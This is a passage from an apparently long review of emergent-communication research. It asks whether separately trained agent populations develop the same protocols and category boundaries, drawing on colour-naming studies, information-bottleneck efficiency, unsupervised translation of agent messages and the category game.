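Longer messages give separate runs more ways to differ. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a game where the sender sees an object with two attributes and the receiver must reconstruct both. In one configuration, each attribute had 100 possible values, giving 10,000 objects, and each message had three symbols from a vocabulary of 100. The agents trained on 90% of the objects and were tested on the rest, which were new combinations of familiar values, as a blue circle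 would be to agents that had seen only blue triangles and red circles.

To describe how a message is organised, Chaabouni and colleagues defined positional disentanglement:

positional disentanglement = the average, over positions j, of [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the symbol in position j, and I is the amount of information it gives about an attribute. The symbol gives the most information about attribute a₁ and the second most about a₂. H(sⱼ) measures how varied the symbols in that position are. A score of 1 means each position concerns a single attribute, as in "blue triangle", where the first word gives the colour and the second the shape. A score near 0 means every position mixes the attributes.

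Two runs of this configuration both reconstructed more than 99% of the new combinations, but their languages were very different. Chaabouni and colleagues scrambled parts of each sender's messages to see what its own receiver could still recover:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positional disentanglement | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| First attribute recovered when only the third symbol is intact | 89% | 8% |
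| Second attribute recovered when only the second symbol is intact | 68% | 4% |
| Both attributes recovered when only the first symbol is scrambled | 61% | 6% |

In run 1, the third symbol mostly stood for the first attribute and the second symbol for the second attribute, while the first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguities. In run 2, each symbol carried some information about both attributes, and when any one symbol was scrambled, the receiver recovered each attribute only 15% to 31% of the time.

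Renaming the symbols cannot turn one of these languages into the other, even if each position has its own dictionary, because it does not change how much information each position gives about each attribute. After any renaming, run 1's language would still score 0.70 and run 2's would still score 0.05.

A dictionary of whole messages would work, however. Both runs gave nearly every object its own message, so their messages partition the objects the same way, and a list of 10,000 paired messages would translate between them. But the list would have to include every object, whereas the agents could describe combinations they had never seen. Whether relabelling restores understanding therefore depends on whether the dictionary translates symbols or complete messages.

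Among runs of the same configuration with more than 98% accuracy on new combinations, positional disentanglement ranged from 0.02 to 0.72, so these two runs were not unusual. Chaabouni and colleagues also tested 141 configurations for a correlation between accuracy and three measures of structure, and found a significant one in only four. Having to describe new objects did not push the runs towards one kind of language.

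New receivers learned more structured languages faster. Chaabouni and colleagues kept 30 trained senders fixed and trained new receivers to understand them. In the three-symbol configuration, positional disentanglement, a measure of structure, correlated at 0.87 with learning speed for receivers of the original design. This doesn't show whether receivers could understand a structured language without training.

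Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) found in *GLOSSOGEN* that, under a tight limit on message length, teams of agents built on large language models also invented different codes in different runs, even when the same model powered the agents.

### Translating the messages into English

Another way to compare protocols is to translate each one into a human language. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, did this without messages paired with English sentences. In their referential games, the sender described a photograph in six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver tried to pick it out from ten candidates. The receiver succeeded in 71% to 80% of rounds, depending on the version of the game.

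The translator started as a language model that had already learned English. Levy and colleagues then trained it on the agents' messages and on a separate collection of English photo captions, using two exercises:

- In denoising, the model gets a message or caption with symbols or words missing or out of order and has to restore the original.
- In back-translation, it translates a message into English and then back again, and learns to reproduce the message it started with. It does the same with captions in the other direction.

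The method relies on messages and captions describing similar scenes in similar proportions, so that the two collections have patterns in common.

The translations were rough but not random. Levy and colleagues scored them with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those in human references. Average scores for the four versions of the game ranged from 6.1 to 9.2, compared with 0.07 for messages from untrained agents. The same system scored 5.65 translating Chinese captions. For one photograph, the human caption described two people in front of a truck, and the translated message described them in front of a bus.

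Levy and colleagues then compared protocols from different seeds on the same test photographs. How well a photograph's message translated in one run had almost no correlation with how well its message translated in another. They infer that each run had developed its own linguistic structures.

Some of the differences in scores may come from the translator, because its translations were far from perfect and it had to learn each protocol afresh. With a perfect translator, the differences would be strong evidence that the protocols differ in more than their labels, since two protocols that differed only in their labels would have identical translations and so the same score on every photograph.

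Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, showed how large such differences can be. They repeatedly trained a translation system of this general kind on the same texts. When the French texts came from United Nations documents and the English ones from the web, five of ten runs produced a word dictionary with less than 0.1% accuracy and the other five exceeded 15%. One complete system scored 3.9 on BLEU and another 17.4, although only the randomness in training differed. Most of their other combinations of texts gave stable results. Levy and colleagues' average scores varied little between protocols, so a collapse of this kind is unlikely there, but their translators could still have made different mistakes on different photographs.

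Even unrelated protocols should produce somewhat positively correlated scores, because some photographs are easier to caption than others. People describe a tennis player on a court in much the same words, so a translator that often guesses "a man on a tennis court" will do well on those photographs whatever the protocol. The near-zero correlation therefore suggests that noise in the scores hid much of what the runs had in common.

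The scores also measure only the quality of each translation, so whether two translations score alike doesn't show whether they describe the same thing. Uncorrelated scores are therefore weak evidence that the protocols are distinct, though that conclusion may be right.

Levy and colleagues could check this by training two translators on a single protocol. If those two gave similar scores and translators for different protocols did not, the differences would have to come from the protocols. Their system also translates English into messages, which allows a more direct test. It could translate one run's message into English and then into a second run's code, and the second run's receiver could try to pick out the photograph. This would be a cross-play test with a much more flexible mapping than a permutation.

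### What a fair test needs

Marincat (2026) ran a more careful alignment test in *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, although the agents exchange vectors instead of symbols. Each of six teams is a chain of four copies of a small language model. Every copy reads one arithmetic instruction, applies it to the running result and passes the new result on as a pair of vectors. The result is always one of 17 values, so the task gives all six teams the same 17 categories.

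Marincat took vectors from one team and inserted them into another, for all 30 ordered pairs. The test compared four treatments, from no translation at all to a rotation, a linear map and a small neural network. Several precautions made the results easier to interpret:

- Marincat fitted the translations on nine of the values and tested them on the other eight, with different wordings and programs.
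- Every team first had to succeed with its own vectors, and all of them did so perfectly.
- A shuffled control checked that the receiving team was really using the inserted vectors.
- The rules for counting a translation as successful were fixed before any test score was known.

Two teams that started from the same weights but saw their training data in a different order understood each other perfectly without translation. A second such pair partly understood each other. The other 26 ordered pairs started from different weights, and all failed under every treatment. On the eight unfamiliar values, these 26 pairs averaged 4% without translation and 36% with rotation, the best method.

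The rotation worked almost perfectly for the nine values it was fitted on, averaging 99.8% accuracy when Marincat tested them at new positions in the chain. Its failure on the other eight values is weaker evidence against relabelling than it appears, because the rotation acted like a dictionary with nine entries, and knowing some entries for arbitrary symbols does not reveal the rest. Since the task fixes the categories here, the result is compatible with shared categories under different labels. Marincat also warns that the failures do not prove that translation between these teams is impossible.

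For protocols made of symbols, a fair test should therefore hold back some episodes but use every symbol when choosing the relabelling. In Chauhan and Bera's task, an experimenter could try all 24 permutations on half of the episodes and score the best one on the other half. That would remove the advantage of keeping the best of many attempts. It would also choose the relabelling by success, whereas Chauhan and Bera chose theirs by matching the symbols of two senders.

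The game matters as much as the procedure. If the game has several steps, every context needs enough data. Chauhan and Bera say that testing their theorem properly would require a task with balanced contexts, which they have not built. The game should also meet the theorem's other conditions, especially scarce messages and a single best partition.

The estimate also depends on the number of runs. With eight seeds, the difference between Chauhan and Bera's two kinds of dictionary was +0.5 points of the gap, with an interval from −4.5 to +4.7. With 25 seeds, it was −2.2, with an interval that excluded zero.

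An experimenter should also test the procedure on two protocols known to be relabellings of each other, such as a trained pair's protocol and a copy with its symbols permuted. If the procedure doesn't restore full success there, a low score for independently trained agents is weak evidence that their protocols differ. It would also help to compare partitions directly, by counting how often two senders agree that two inputs should get the same message. This count requires no dictionary or receiver, and it suits games with few messages and many similar inputs, such as naming colours.

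## Does pressure for efficiency fix one set of category boundaries?

Colour naming is the best-studied case in which researchers can compare category boundaries without first matching up the words. Linguists have recorded how people in many societies group colours under words, so researchers can also compare artificial agents with humans. Much of this research assumes that a good vocabulary has to be both simple and informative. Whether separate runs arrive at the same categories then depends on whether one way of dividing up the colours strikes that balance clearly better than the others.

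### The World Color Survey and the information bottleneck

The World Color Survey recorded colour names in 110 unwritten languages of non-industrialised societies. Interviewers asked an average of 25 speakers of each language to name the same 330 colour chips. The chips cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten neutral shades. Researchers usually represent each chip as a point in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people.

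Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, used the survey to test whether colour vocabularies are efficient. They treat naming as a game. A speaker has a colour in mind, but only approximately, so her meaning M is a set of probabilities spread over the chips near the target. She says a word W, and an ideal listener uses it to form the best possible estimate of the colour U she was thinking of. Two quantities describe the vocabulary:

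complexity = I(M; W)

accuracy = I(W; U)

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A vocabulary with a single word for all colours has zero complexity and zero accuracy, and one with a separate word for every chip has the most of both. The information bottleneck principle selects the vocabularies that minimise

I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

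where β sets how much accuracy counts. A word can inform the listener about the colour only by way of the speaker's meaning, so accuracy never exceeds complexity. With β at 1 or below, extra words therefore never pay for themselves, and a single word is best. As β rises above 1, the number of categories in the best vocabulary grows in steps. The best accuracy at each level of complexity forms a curve that no vocabulary can rise above.

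Zaslavsky and colleagues found that all the languages lie close to this curve. For each language, they found the best-fitting value of β and computed the optimal vocabulary at that value. These optimal vocabularies resembled the human ones far more closely than did the vocabularies from an earlier theory that measures complexity by counting words. One number per language therefore accounted for much of the variation between languages.

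Neither formula depends on which word goes with which category. Both also assume an ideal listener and a channel without noise. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025), which extends these measures to words for relatives, points out that these assumptions are not always realistic. An emergent protocol's score therefore measures the sender's categories, not how well its own partner understands them, let alone a receiver from another run.

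### Measuring the distance between two vocabularies

Two vocabularies can have the same complexity and accuracy and still group colours differently, so researchers need a separate measure of difference. The usual one for colour is gNID, the generalised normalised information distance. For vocabularies with sharp boundaries, the underlying formula, which *Modelling-based experiment retrieval* (2015) uses to compare groupings of gene-expression data, is

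distance = 1 − I(S; S′) / max{H(S), H(S′)}

Here S and S′ are the categories that the two vocabularies give to the same randomly chosen chip, and H(S) is the entropy of S, a measure of how varied the categories are. The distance ranges from 0, when each category determines the other (as when only the labels differ), to 1, when knowing one category gives no information about the other.

Speakers of a language sometimes give the same chip different names, and the formula would then produce a nonzero distance between a vocabulary and itself. gNID avoids this by replacing each entropy with the mutual information between two independent namings of a chip in the same vocabulary.

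The resulting numbers are hard to picture, so a simple case helps. Suppose two vocabularies each divide a ring of colours into five equal categories, and every boundary in the second is slightly further round the ring. If a share p of the chips changes category, the distance is

[−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] / log₂ 5

| Chips that change category | Distance |
|---|---|
| 14% | 0.25 |
| 18% | 0.29 |
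| 30% | 0.38 |

Real vocabularies are less regular, but the table gives a rough idea of the scale.

The ring also explains why comparing runs with human languages cannot show whether the runs agree with each other. Suppose one run's boundaries lie 14% of a category's width clockwise of a language's boundaries, and another run's lie 14% anticlockwise. Each run is 0.25 from the language, but the runs are 0.37 from each other. Runs could also agree closely on a partition that no language uses.

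### Pairs of networks that learn to name colours

Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, trained pairs of networks in a game with the survey's chips. The speaker sees one chip and sends one of 50 possible words. The listener gets only the word and chooses a chip from all 330. The pair earns

reward = exp(−0.001 × d²)

where d is the CIELAB distance between the two chips. A choice 10 units away earns 0.90, and one 50 units away earns 0.08. The researchers added random noise to the colours that the speaker saw. Noisier colours led the agents to use fewer words, so Kågebäck and colleagues could get vocabularies of different sizes by training 25 pairs at each of ten noise levels. The vocabularies were about as efficient as human ones with the same number of words.

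They also compared the runs with one another, which few colour studies do. Their measure was the adjusted Rand index. It counts how often two partitions treat a pair of chips alike and subtracts the matches expected by chance, so that identical partitions score 1 and randomly scattered ones score 0 on average. Most runs used continuous messages in training and single words afterwards, but some used single words throughout:

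| Number of words | Run and run | Run and run, single words throughout | Language and language | Run and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
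| 11 | 0.54 | – | 0.47 | 0.31 |

At every vocabulary size, runs resembled one another more than they resembled human languages. With six or more words, they agreed about as well as human languages do with each other. (The high human scores for three and ten words come from only four and two languages, respectively.) But the agreement is far from complete. If colours behaved like a ring of six equal categories, a score of 0.54 would mean that a listener from another run would put about one colour in four in the wrong category, even after the best relabelling.

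It is also easy for runs to score above zero. Two vocabularies that each divide a ring into six equal categories, starting at random points, score 0.60 on average. Colours vary in lightness and saturation as well as hue, so compact categories in random positions would probably score lower on the real chips. Kågebäck and colleagues had no baseline of this kind, though they mention rotating a real language's categories as a comparison for future work. Without such a baseline, we can't tell how much of the agreement arises only because all the runs group similar colours together.

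If colours formed a perfectly even ring, rotating a set of category boundaries would not change its efficiency, so pressure for efficiency could not fix their position. The real colour space is irregular. Kågebäck and colleagues describe earlier work by Regier and others, who rotated languages' colour categories around the hue circle and found that the rotated versions grouped similar colours less well. The irregularity should therefore favour some positions, though perhaps not strongly enough for every run to find the same one.

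Runs with three to five words agreed least. Kågebäck and colleagues suspect that the heavy noise needed to get such small vocabularies was the cause, because it may have hidden much of the information about distances between colours. The small vocabularies also had no clear light–dark distinction, although Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 that languages typically acquire this distinction first. It may be missing because the noise was equally strong in all three dimensions of CIELAB, while the chips vary least in lightness.

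Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, used an easier game, in which the listener picks the target from two chips. The speaker has 1,024 words, more than enough to name every chip separately. The researchers ran 20 seeds at each of seven difficulty levels, set by how similar the two chips could be, and kept the 60 runs that reached at least 95% success.

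All 60 vocabularies lay near the theoretical limit, with complexities between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, almost the same range as human languages. The task did not require the networks to keep complexity this low. At the middle level of difficulty, the most successful pair won 98.8% of rounds with a complexity of 2.68 bits. A standard clustering algorithm could produce vocabularies that won every round, but these had complexities of at least 3.75 bits.

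To find out what caused this efficiency, Chaabouni and colleagues varied how discrete the messages were in training. They ranged from a single word to a blend of many words, which can carry much more information. Less discrete messages led to more complex vocabularies, and with the least discrete ones the vocabularies also moved off the curve, even though the agents still won the game. Facebook AI's *AI names colors much as humans do* (2021), a summary by the same team, suggests that human languages may be efficient because they use discrete symbols. Discrete messages also confined separate runs to a short stretch of the curve.

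Partitions at the same point on the curve can still differ, because a point consists of only two numbers and a partition assigns 330 chips to categories. Chaabouni and colleagues compared their networks' categories with human ones and found similarities and some differences. Both tend to be convex, for example, meaning that a colour lying between two members of a category also belongs to it. Their main results do not compare the categories from different runs.

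### Many efficient vocabularies are unlike any human one

Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, asked how many different colour vocabularies could score well on efficiency. They generated 800 at random, 100 for each size from three to ten words. They centred each word on a random colour chip, and chips farther from that centre were less likely to get the word. They kept only vocabularies whose complexity fell within the human range.

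All the random vocabularies were close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, and on the whole they were more efficient than the human ones. Yet 302 of them (38%) had a gNID of at least 0.29 from the nearest human language, and these were also more efficient than human languages. Carlsson and colleagues took this threshold from examples that look plainly unlike any language in the survey.

So scattering category centres at random and assigning colours mostly to nearby centres is nearly enough to make a vocabulary efficient. Efficiency does rule out some tidy systems, though. Carlsson and colleagues also built vocabularies that divide the chart into vertical stripes by hue and ignore lightness. These vocabularies had highly convex categories, and networks learned them as easily as human ones, but they were not especially efficient.

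The random vocabularies show why we can infer little about a run's boundaries from a near-optimal score. Near ties were possible even in the earlier three-item example, and 330 chips allow far more. The information bottleneck problem is also non-convex, so a search can settle on a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

### Passing a vocabulary down the generations

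Since efficiency alone does not lead to human-like categories, Carlsson and colleagues looked for a process that would. They used neural iterated learning, in which each generation of agents learns a vocabulary from the one before, uses it, and passes it on. The first generation learns from random pairs of colours and words. Each generation then goes through three phases:

1. Learning. A new speaker with random weights trains on 300 examples of colours that the previous speaker named. A new listener then learns by playing the colour game with this speaker, whose weights stay fixed.
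2. Interaction. Speaker and listener play the same game, and both adjust their weights to earn more reward.
3. Transmission. The speaker names 300 randomly drawn colours, and these examples go to the next generation.

Because the draws can repeat a colour, 300 draws would cover about 197 of the 330 chips if all chips were equally likely. A new speaker has to guess the names of the rest from the examples it got. Irregular categories are hard to guess and tend to disappear, while the game rewards vocabularies that keep useful distinctions. Each chain stopped after 250 generations, or earlier if complexity and accuracy had changed by less than 0.1 bits over the last ten.

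Carlsson and colleagues ran 100 independent chains for each vocabulary size from three to ten words, and another 100 in which the speaker had 100 words available. They also tried each half of the process alone:

| Process | Resulting vocabularies |
|---|---|
| Learning across generations, no communication | Efficient but often too simple; about 6% had one category for all colours |
| Communication within one generation | More informative but too complex, well above the human range |
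| Both | Efficient, and all within the human range of complexity |

The communication-only version is the game of Kågebäck and colleagues with a single generation. Chains that combined both processes ended within the human range even with 100 words available. Their vocabularies were also closer to human ones than the random efficient vocabularies were.

### Where the chains end up

Carlsson and colleagues then sorted the final vocabularies into clusters by their gNID from one another. This is a comparison of runs with runs, and it bears most directly on whether efficient learners converge. The results differed by the number of words:

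- With three words, the chains formed two clusters. The larger one resembled human three-word vocabularies. The smaller one resembled the optimal vocabulary under the information bottleneck, which no language in the survey has.
- With four words, 93% of chains ended in clusters that resembled both the theoretical optimum and a human language. The other 7% had no clear term for dark colours and instead a combination of blue and green that the survey does not contain.
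- With five or six words, all the clusters corresponded fairly well to human languages and to the theoretical optimum.

In the three-word case, not every run reaches the best partition. Most chains ended at a vocabulary that is slightly worse than the optimum but apparently easier to reach, and most of the rest seem to have found the optimum. Human languages with three terms also have the easier vocabulary. Relabelling the words could not make two runs from different clusters match fully.

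For four words, two chains chosen at random would land in the same cluster at most 87% of the time. This limit assumes that all of the 93% fell in a single cluster (0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87), and agreement would be lower if the 93% were spread over more than one.

Carlsson and colleagues tried dividing the vocabularies into two, three or four clusters and kept the division with the best separation, so they could not have found a single cluster, even if all the chains had agreed, or more than four. They describe each cluster by one representative vocabulary, so the results do not show how much the vocabularies within a cluster differ. A table of gNID between every two chains would show both whether the chains form distinct clusters and how much they vary within them.

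In another experiment, Carlsson and colleagues started chains from the 302 random vocabularies that were efficient but unlike any human one. The chains reduced the average distance to the nearest human language from 0.38 to 0.25. In the ring example, that is a drop from 30% to 14% of chips in a different category. The vocabularies also became slightly more efficient as they moved closer to human languages.

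This is good evidence that chains tend to move towards human-like vocabularies even from an unfavourable start, but weaker evidence that they move towards each other. The distance is to the nearest of 110 languages, so one chain could approach a language from Ghana and another a language from Peru. If those languages group colours differently, the chains could do this without coming closer to each other.

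### Putting the trade-off into the training objective

Instead of hoping that efficiency would emerge, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, rewarded it directly. Their agents learn to maximise

λ_U × utility − λ_I × distortion − λ_C × complexity

Utility is success in the game. Distortion is the error in the listener's reconstruction of what the speaker saw, so low distortion means an informative message. The three λ values weight the terms. The agents' words were tokens with positions in a space, as in the team's 2021 work.

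Tucker and colleagues trained agents to play a game of choosing between two colours, using five random seeds, then slowly raised the penalty on complexity. As the penalty rose, the agents merged categories, and their vocabularies stayed close to the theoretical limit throughout. For each of the survey's 110 languages, the researchers found the most similar agent vocabulary, the one with the lowest gNID. They needed the whole range of penalties to find a similar vocabulary for every language.

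The journal version, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, gives the average gNID between each human language and the nearest artificial vocabulary:

| Source of the artificial vocabularies | Average gNID to human languages |
|---|---|
| Agents with the three-part objective | 0.151 |
| Optimal vocabularies under the information bottleneck | 0.18 |
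| Agents with ordinary symbols, rewarded only for success | 0.42 |
| Agents with positioned tokens but without the extra terms | 0.38 |

The agents with the three-part objective came closest to the human vocabularies and beat the theoretical optimum. But each of their runs passed through many vocabularies as the penalty rose, so each human language could be matched against many candidates. The comparison shows that the agents can produce vocabularies like each human one. Neither version of the study compares two seeds at the same penalty, so neither shows whether agents trained from different seeds draw the same boundaries.

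The 2025 objective suggests that pressure for efficiency might not fix one set of category boundaries. Tucker and colleagues added a small penalty on variety in the words used, which they call a tie-breaking term. It pushes agents towards the more human-like vocabularies among those of similar complexity. They would hardly need this term if the trade-off between complexity and informativeness had a single solution.

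The paper also gives a simple example of such a tie. A passenger has two words for telling an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. Dividing the circle of angles into two halves is most informative, but any pair of halves is equally informative. If the only goal is to drive straight, the best division is into "straight" and "veering", which will usually be very unequal. The reward can therefore determine the boundaries when efficiency does not, much as it did in the earlier example of the black and white pixels.

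### Starting from an existing vocabulary

In more recent work on colour, agents start with a human vocabulary instead of none. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025), in *NeLLCom-Lex*, first taught networks English colour names from about 12,400 rounds of a game between people. The networks then played a similar game with each other for reward, in which the speaker named one of three colours and the listener had to pick it out. Like people, the agents learned to use more specific names when the three colours were similar.

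All the runs begin with English, so they test whether a shared partition survives further training, not whether independent agents invent the same categories. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, found that it survives only partly. After playing with one partner, speakers used terms such as "green" for scattered, non-convex regions of the colour space. The agents still understood each other, and Zhang and colleagues compare their codes to the private agreements that people reach in conversation.

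One remedy was to repeat the examples of rare colour words in the first phase, which led the agents to keep a larger vocabulary. The other was to have each speaker play with five or 30 listeners in turn, which made the categories more convex. A moderate amount of repetition with several listeners produced the vocabularies closest to English.

Zhang and colleagues repeated every experiment with ten seeds but compared the results only with the human vocabulary, so we do not know whether the ten speakers distorted "green" in similar ways. The result is still evidence against the idea that communication reliably moves vocabularies towards one efficient partition, because these agents started from the same human categories and moved away from them when rewarded for success with a single partner.

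### How far efficiency narrows the choice

Efficiency rules out almost all possible partitions. There are more than 10¹⁵⁶ ways to divide 330 colour chips among three words, and most of them scatter each word across unrelated colours. The chains of Carlsson and colleagues began from random examples and ended in two clusters. In several different games, agents that need to communicate with few discrete words find compact, efficient categories.

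Pressure for efficiency leaves two things open. The first is where on the curve a run stops. Chaabouni and colleagues calculated that all the vocabularies they studied, human and artificial, correspond to values of β between 1 and 1.14. The best number of categories changes several times within that narrow range, so two runs that weight accuracy slightly differently could end up with different numbers of words.

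The second is which partition a run finds at that point on the curve. The results for three and four words suggest that runs favour a few partitions, some slightly worse than the best. Kågebäck and colleagues' scores suggest looser agreement, with runs sharing many groupings but not exact boundaries. Their agents had one generation, whereas the chains had many, so passing a vocabulary between generations may narrow the choice further. Comparing the two directly would require the same measure for both, and none of these studies reports a cross-play score, with or without relabelling.

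All the agents that invented their own vocabularies received colours as points in CIELAB, a space that models human vision. Some of their agreement with each other and with people may come from that shared colour space rather than from pressure for efficiency.

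## Does agreement come from the world or from shared perception and network design?

Agents in separate runs can agree because of the world they talk about. Some things occur more often than others, some properties tend to go together, and a short vocabulary has to follow these patterns to be useful. Agents can also agree because they are alike, for example because they use the same pre-trained vision network or have the same limits on which colours they can tell apart. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about agreement that comes from the world, so runs that agree only because of a common design lend it little support. Researchers can separate the two causes by changing one and holding the other fixed.

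### The category game

Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto, in *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories*, built a model called the category game, in which a population divides a continuous range, such as hue, into named categories. The agents are simple programs that follow fixed rules, with no neural networks and no gradients. Hue is a line from 0 to 1. Every agent starts with a single category that covers the whole line and has no name. A round goes like this:

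1. The program picks a speaker and a hearer at random and shows both of them the same few colours, usually two. It never shows two colours that are too close together for the agents to tell apart.
2. The speaker alone learns which colour is the topic. If another colour in the scene falls in the same category, the speaker splits the category halfway between the two. Each new category keeps the old one's words and gets a new word as well.
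3. The speaker utters the word that last succeeded for the topic's category. If no word has succeeded yet, it uses the newest.
4. The hearer looks for its own categories that carry this word and contain a colour from the scene, and points to that colour. If there are several candidates, it guesses. If there are none, the round fails.
5. The speaker reveals the topic, and the hearer splits its own category if it needs to. After a success, both agents delete every other word for the topic's category. After a failure, the hearer adds the speaker's word to its category.

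Suppose Ann and Bob play their first round with colours at 0.2 and 0.6, and the topic is 0.2. Ann splits the line at 0.4, invents "wabo" for the left part and "tiku" for the right, and says "wabo". Bob does not know the word, so the round fails. After Ann points to 0.2, Bob also splits his line at 0.4 and names the left part "wabo". The next time Ann uses "wabo" for a colour below 0.4 and the other colour is above it, Bob will choose correctly.

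At first the population accumulates many words for the same colours. Successful rounds then eliminate competing words until each category has one word. After that, words start to spread across category boundaries. If Ann's boundary is at 0.40 and Bob's is at 0.45, a colour at 0.42 is "tiku" for Ann but "wabo" for Bob. After two such rounds, Bob may use "tiku" on both sides of his boundary, so his two categories become one in communication.

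This merging slows so much that the population seems to settle. Agents may be able to make hundreds of distinctions, but they end up with roughly 10 to 30 named categories. Members of the same population agree on 90% to 100% of the resulting pattern.

Puglisi and colleagues also varied the environment. When they drew the colours from photographs of landscapes instead of evenly from the line, agents formed narrower categories where colours were common. The frequency of colours in the environment therefore affects categories in this model. But each example follows a single population, so it does not show whether a second population in the same landscape would put its boundaries in the same places.

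### Worlds of fifty isolated populations

Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns*, compared many populations, using the category game to imitate the World Color Survey. They let 50 populations of 50 agents develop colour words in isolation and called each such collection a world. Populations within a world differed only in the random sequence of their games. There were two kinds of world:

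- In a human world, agents had human visual resolution. People can detect smaller changes of wavelength in some parts of the spectrum than in others, and a curve called the just noticeable difference gives the smallest detectable change at each point.
- In a neutral world, agents could detect the same change everywhere, 0.0143 of the line, which is the average of the human values.

The program drew colours at random from the whole line, so the environment had no favoured places for boundaries.

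To measure how much the populations of a world differ, Baronchelli and colleagues used a formula that Kay and Regier had devised in 2003 for the real survey:

D = the sum, over all pairs of languages (l, l*) and all colour terms c in l, of the distance from c to the nearest term c* in l*

Here the position of a term is the centre of its category. Suppose one population has centres at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and another has them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7. The distances from the first population to the second are 0.05, 0 and 0.1, and they are the same in the other direction, so D is 0.3. The formula doesn't use the words themselves, so D can compare partitions without matching the words of one population to those of the other. A low value means that the populations put their categories in similar places.

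Kay and Regier had compared the real languages with 1,000 randomised versions of the survey, made by rotating each language's terms in colour space. On average, the randomised versions were 1.14 times as dispersed as the real languages. In the simulations, the neutral worlds were about 1.14 times as dispersed as the human worlds. Both kinds of world had the same environment and rules, so the greater regularity of the human worlds must have come from the agents' vision.

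The effect is modest, since a ratio of 1.14 means that human vision brought categories in different populations only about 12% closer together. Baronchelli and colleagues stress that any two groups still develop quite different categories, and that the regularity appears only in statistics over many populations. The match with the real survey is also inexact, despite the two identical figures. When Baronchelli and colleagues changed the population size, the number of colours in a scene or the time of measurement, the ratio stayed within 10% of the real one, which allows values from about 1.03 to 1.25.

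Perception and the world are also hard to separate completely in people. Human vision may have adapted to the colours that mattered in our ancestors' surroundings, in which case its biases would carry some information about the world. The simulated agents had no such history. Programmers gave them their vision, and populations with the same vision became more alike.

### How far one population can stray

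If perception causes the agreement, changing perception should change how much populations agree. Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2015) tested this in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* by giving agents artificial resolution curves, which they made by fitting a smooth formula to the human curve and increasing the number of bumps. Populations with bumpier curves developed more similar categories. Colour names might therefore have been more uniform across languages if human vision were more irregular.

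They also recorded where the categories fell. In 600 populations with human vision, category centres were more common where vision was sharper, at least in the middle of the line. Near the two ends, the centres clustered at regular intervals in both these and neutral populations. No centre can lie right at the end of the line, so the first category starts from a fixed point and the next ones follow in order. This part of the agreement comes from the agents' world, specifically the range of colours the experimenters chose.

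Populations with the same vision and the same world could still develop very different protocols. Among 5,000 populations with human vision, the number of categories mostly ranged from 9 to 19. The most common number was 14, found in about 1,300 populations, so two populations chosen at random would have the same number at most about 26% of the time. When the numbers differ, no relabelling can make the two protocols match fully.

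Even among the populations with 14 categories, a few were much further from the average pattern than the rest. When Baronchelli and colleagues placed 14 centres at random, the average distance was larger, but after they adjusted for this, extreme cases were rarer than in the simulations. They attribute the extremes to accidents in the early games, which can fix a boundary in an unusual place that later games build on.

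People who pass on colour terms also move towards common patterns. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) showed participants examples from invented systems of colour terms and asked them to classify other colours. Each person's answers became the next person's examples, and the systems came to resemble those of real languages. But all the participants had human vision and already spoke a language with colour terms, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of the world from that of shared perception and language.

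### The same objects seen with different biases

Neural networks allow a sharper test, because an experimenter can change how an agent perceives objects without changing the objects. In *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) used pictures of 64 kinds of object, combining four colours, four sizes and four shapes. The sender described a target in three symbols from a vocabulary of four, which gives exactly 64 possible messages. The receiver then had to pick the target from three pictures.

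Before the game, Ohmer and colleagues trained the agents' vision networks to recognise the 64 kinds of object. To create a colour bias, they changed the training labels. The label for a picture of a tiny red cylinder gave 40% of the weight to "tiny red cylinder" and divided the other 60% among the 15 other red objects, so the network learned to represent red objects as similar. They used the same method to make networks with a bias for size, for shape or for all three attributes.

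Agents can do well in the game without describing every attribute. A message that conveys only the colour lets the receiver succeed in about 78% of rounds, because most distractors have a different colour. Conveying two attributes raises this to about 95%. The agents succeeded in 91% to 97% of rounds, a rate they could reach while leaving out much of any one attribute.

Ohmer and colleagues measured how much the messages conveyed about each attribute on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Over 20 runs for each type of agent, the average was 0.868 for the attribute the agents' vision favoured and 0.468 for the others. Agents with different vision therefore formed different categories, even though the world and the game were the same.

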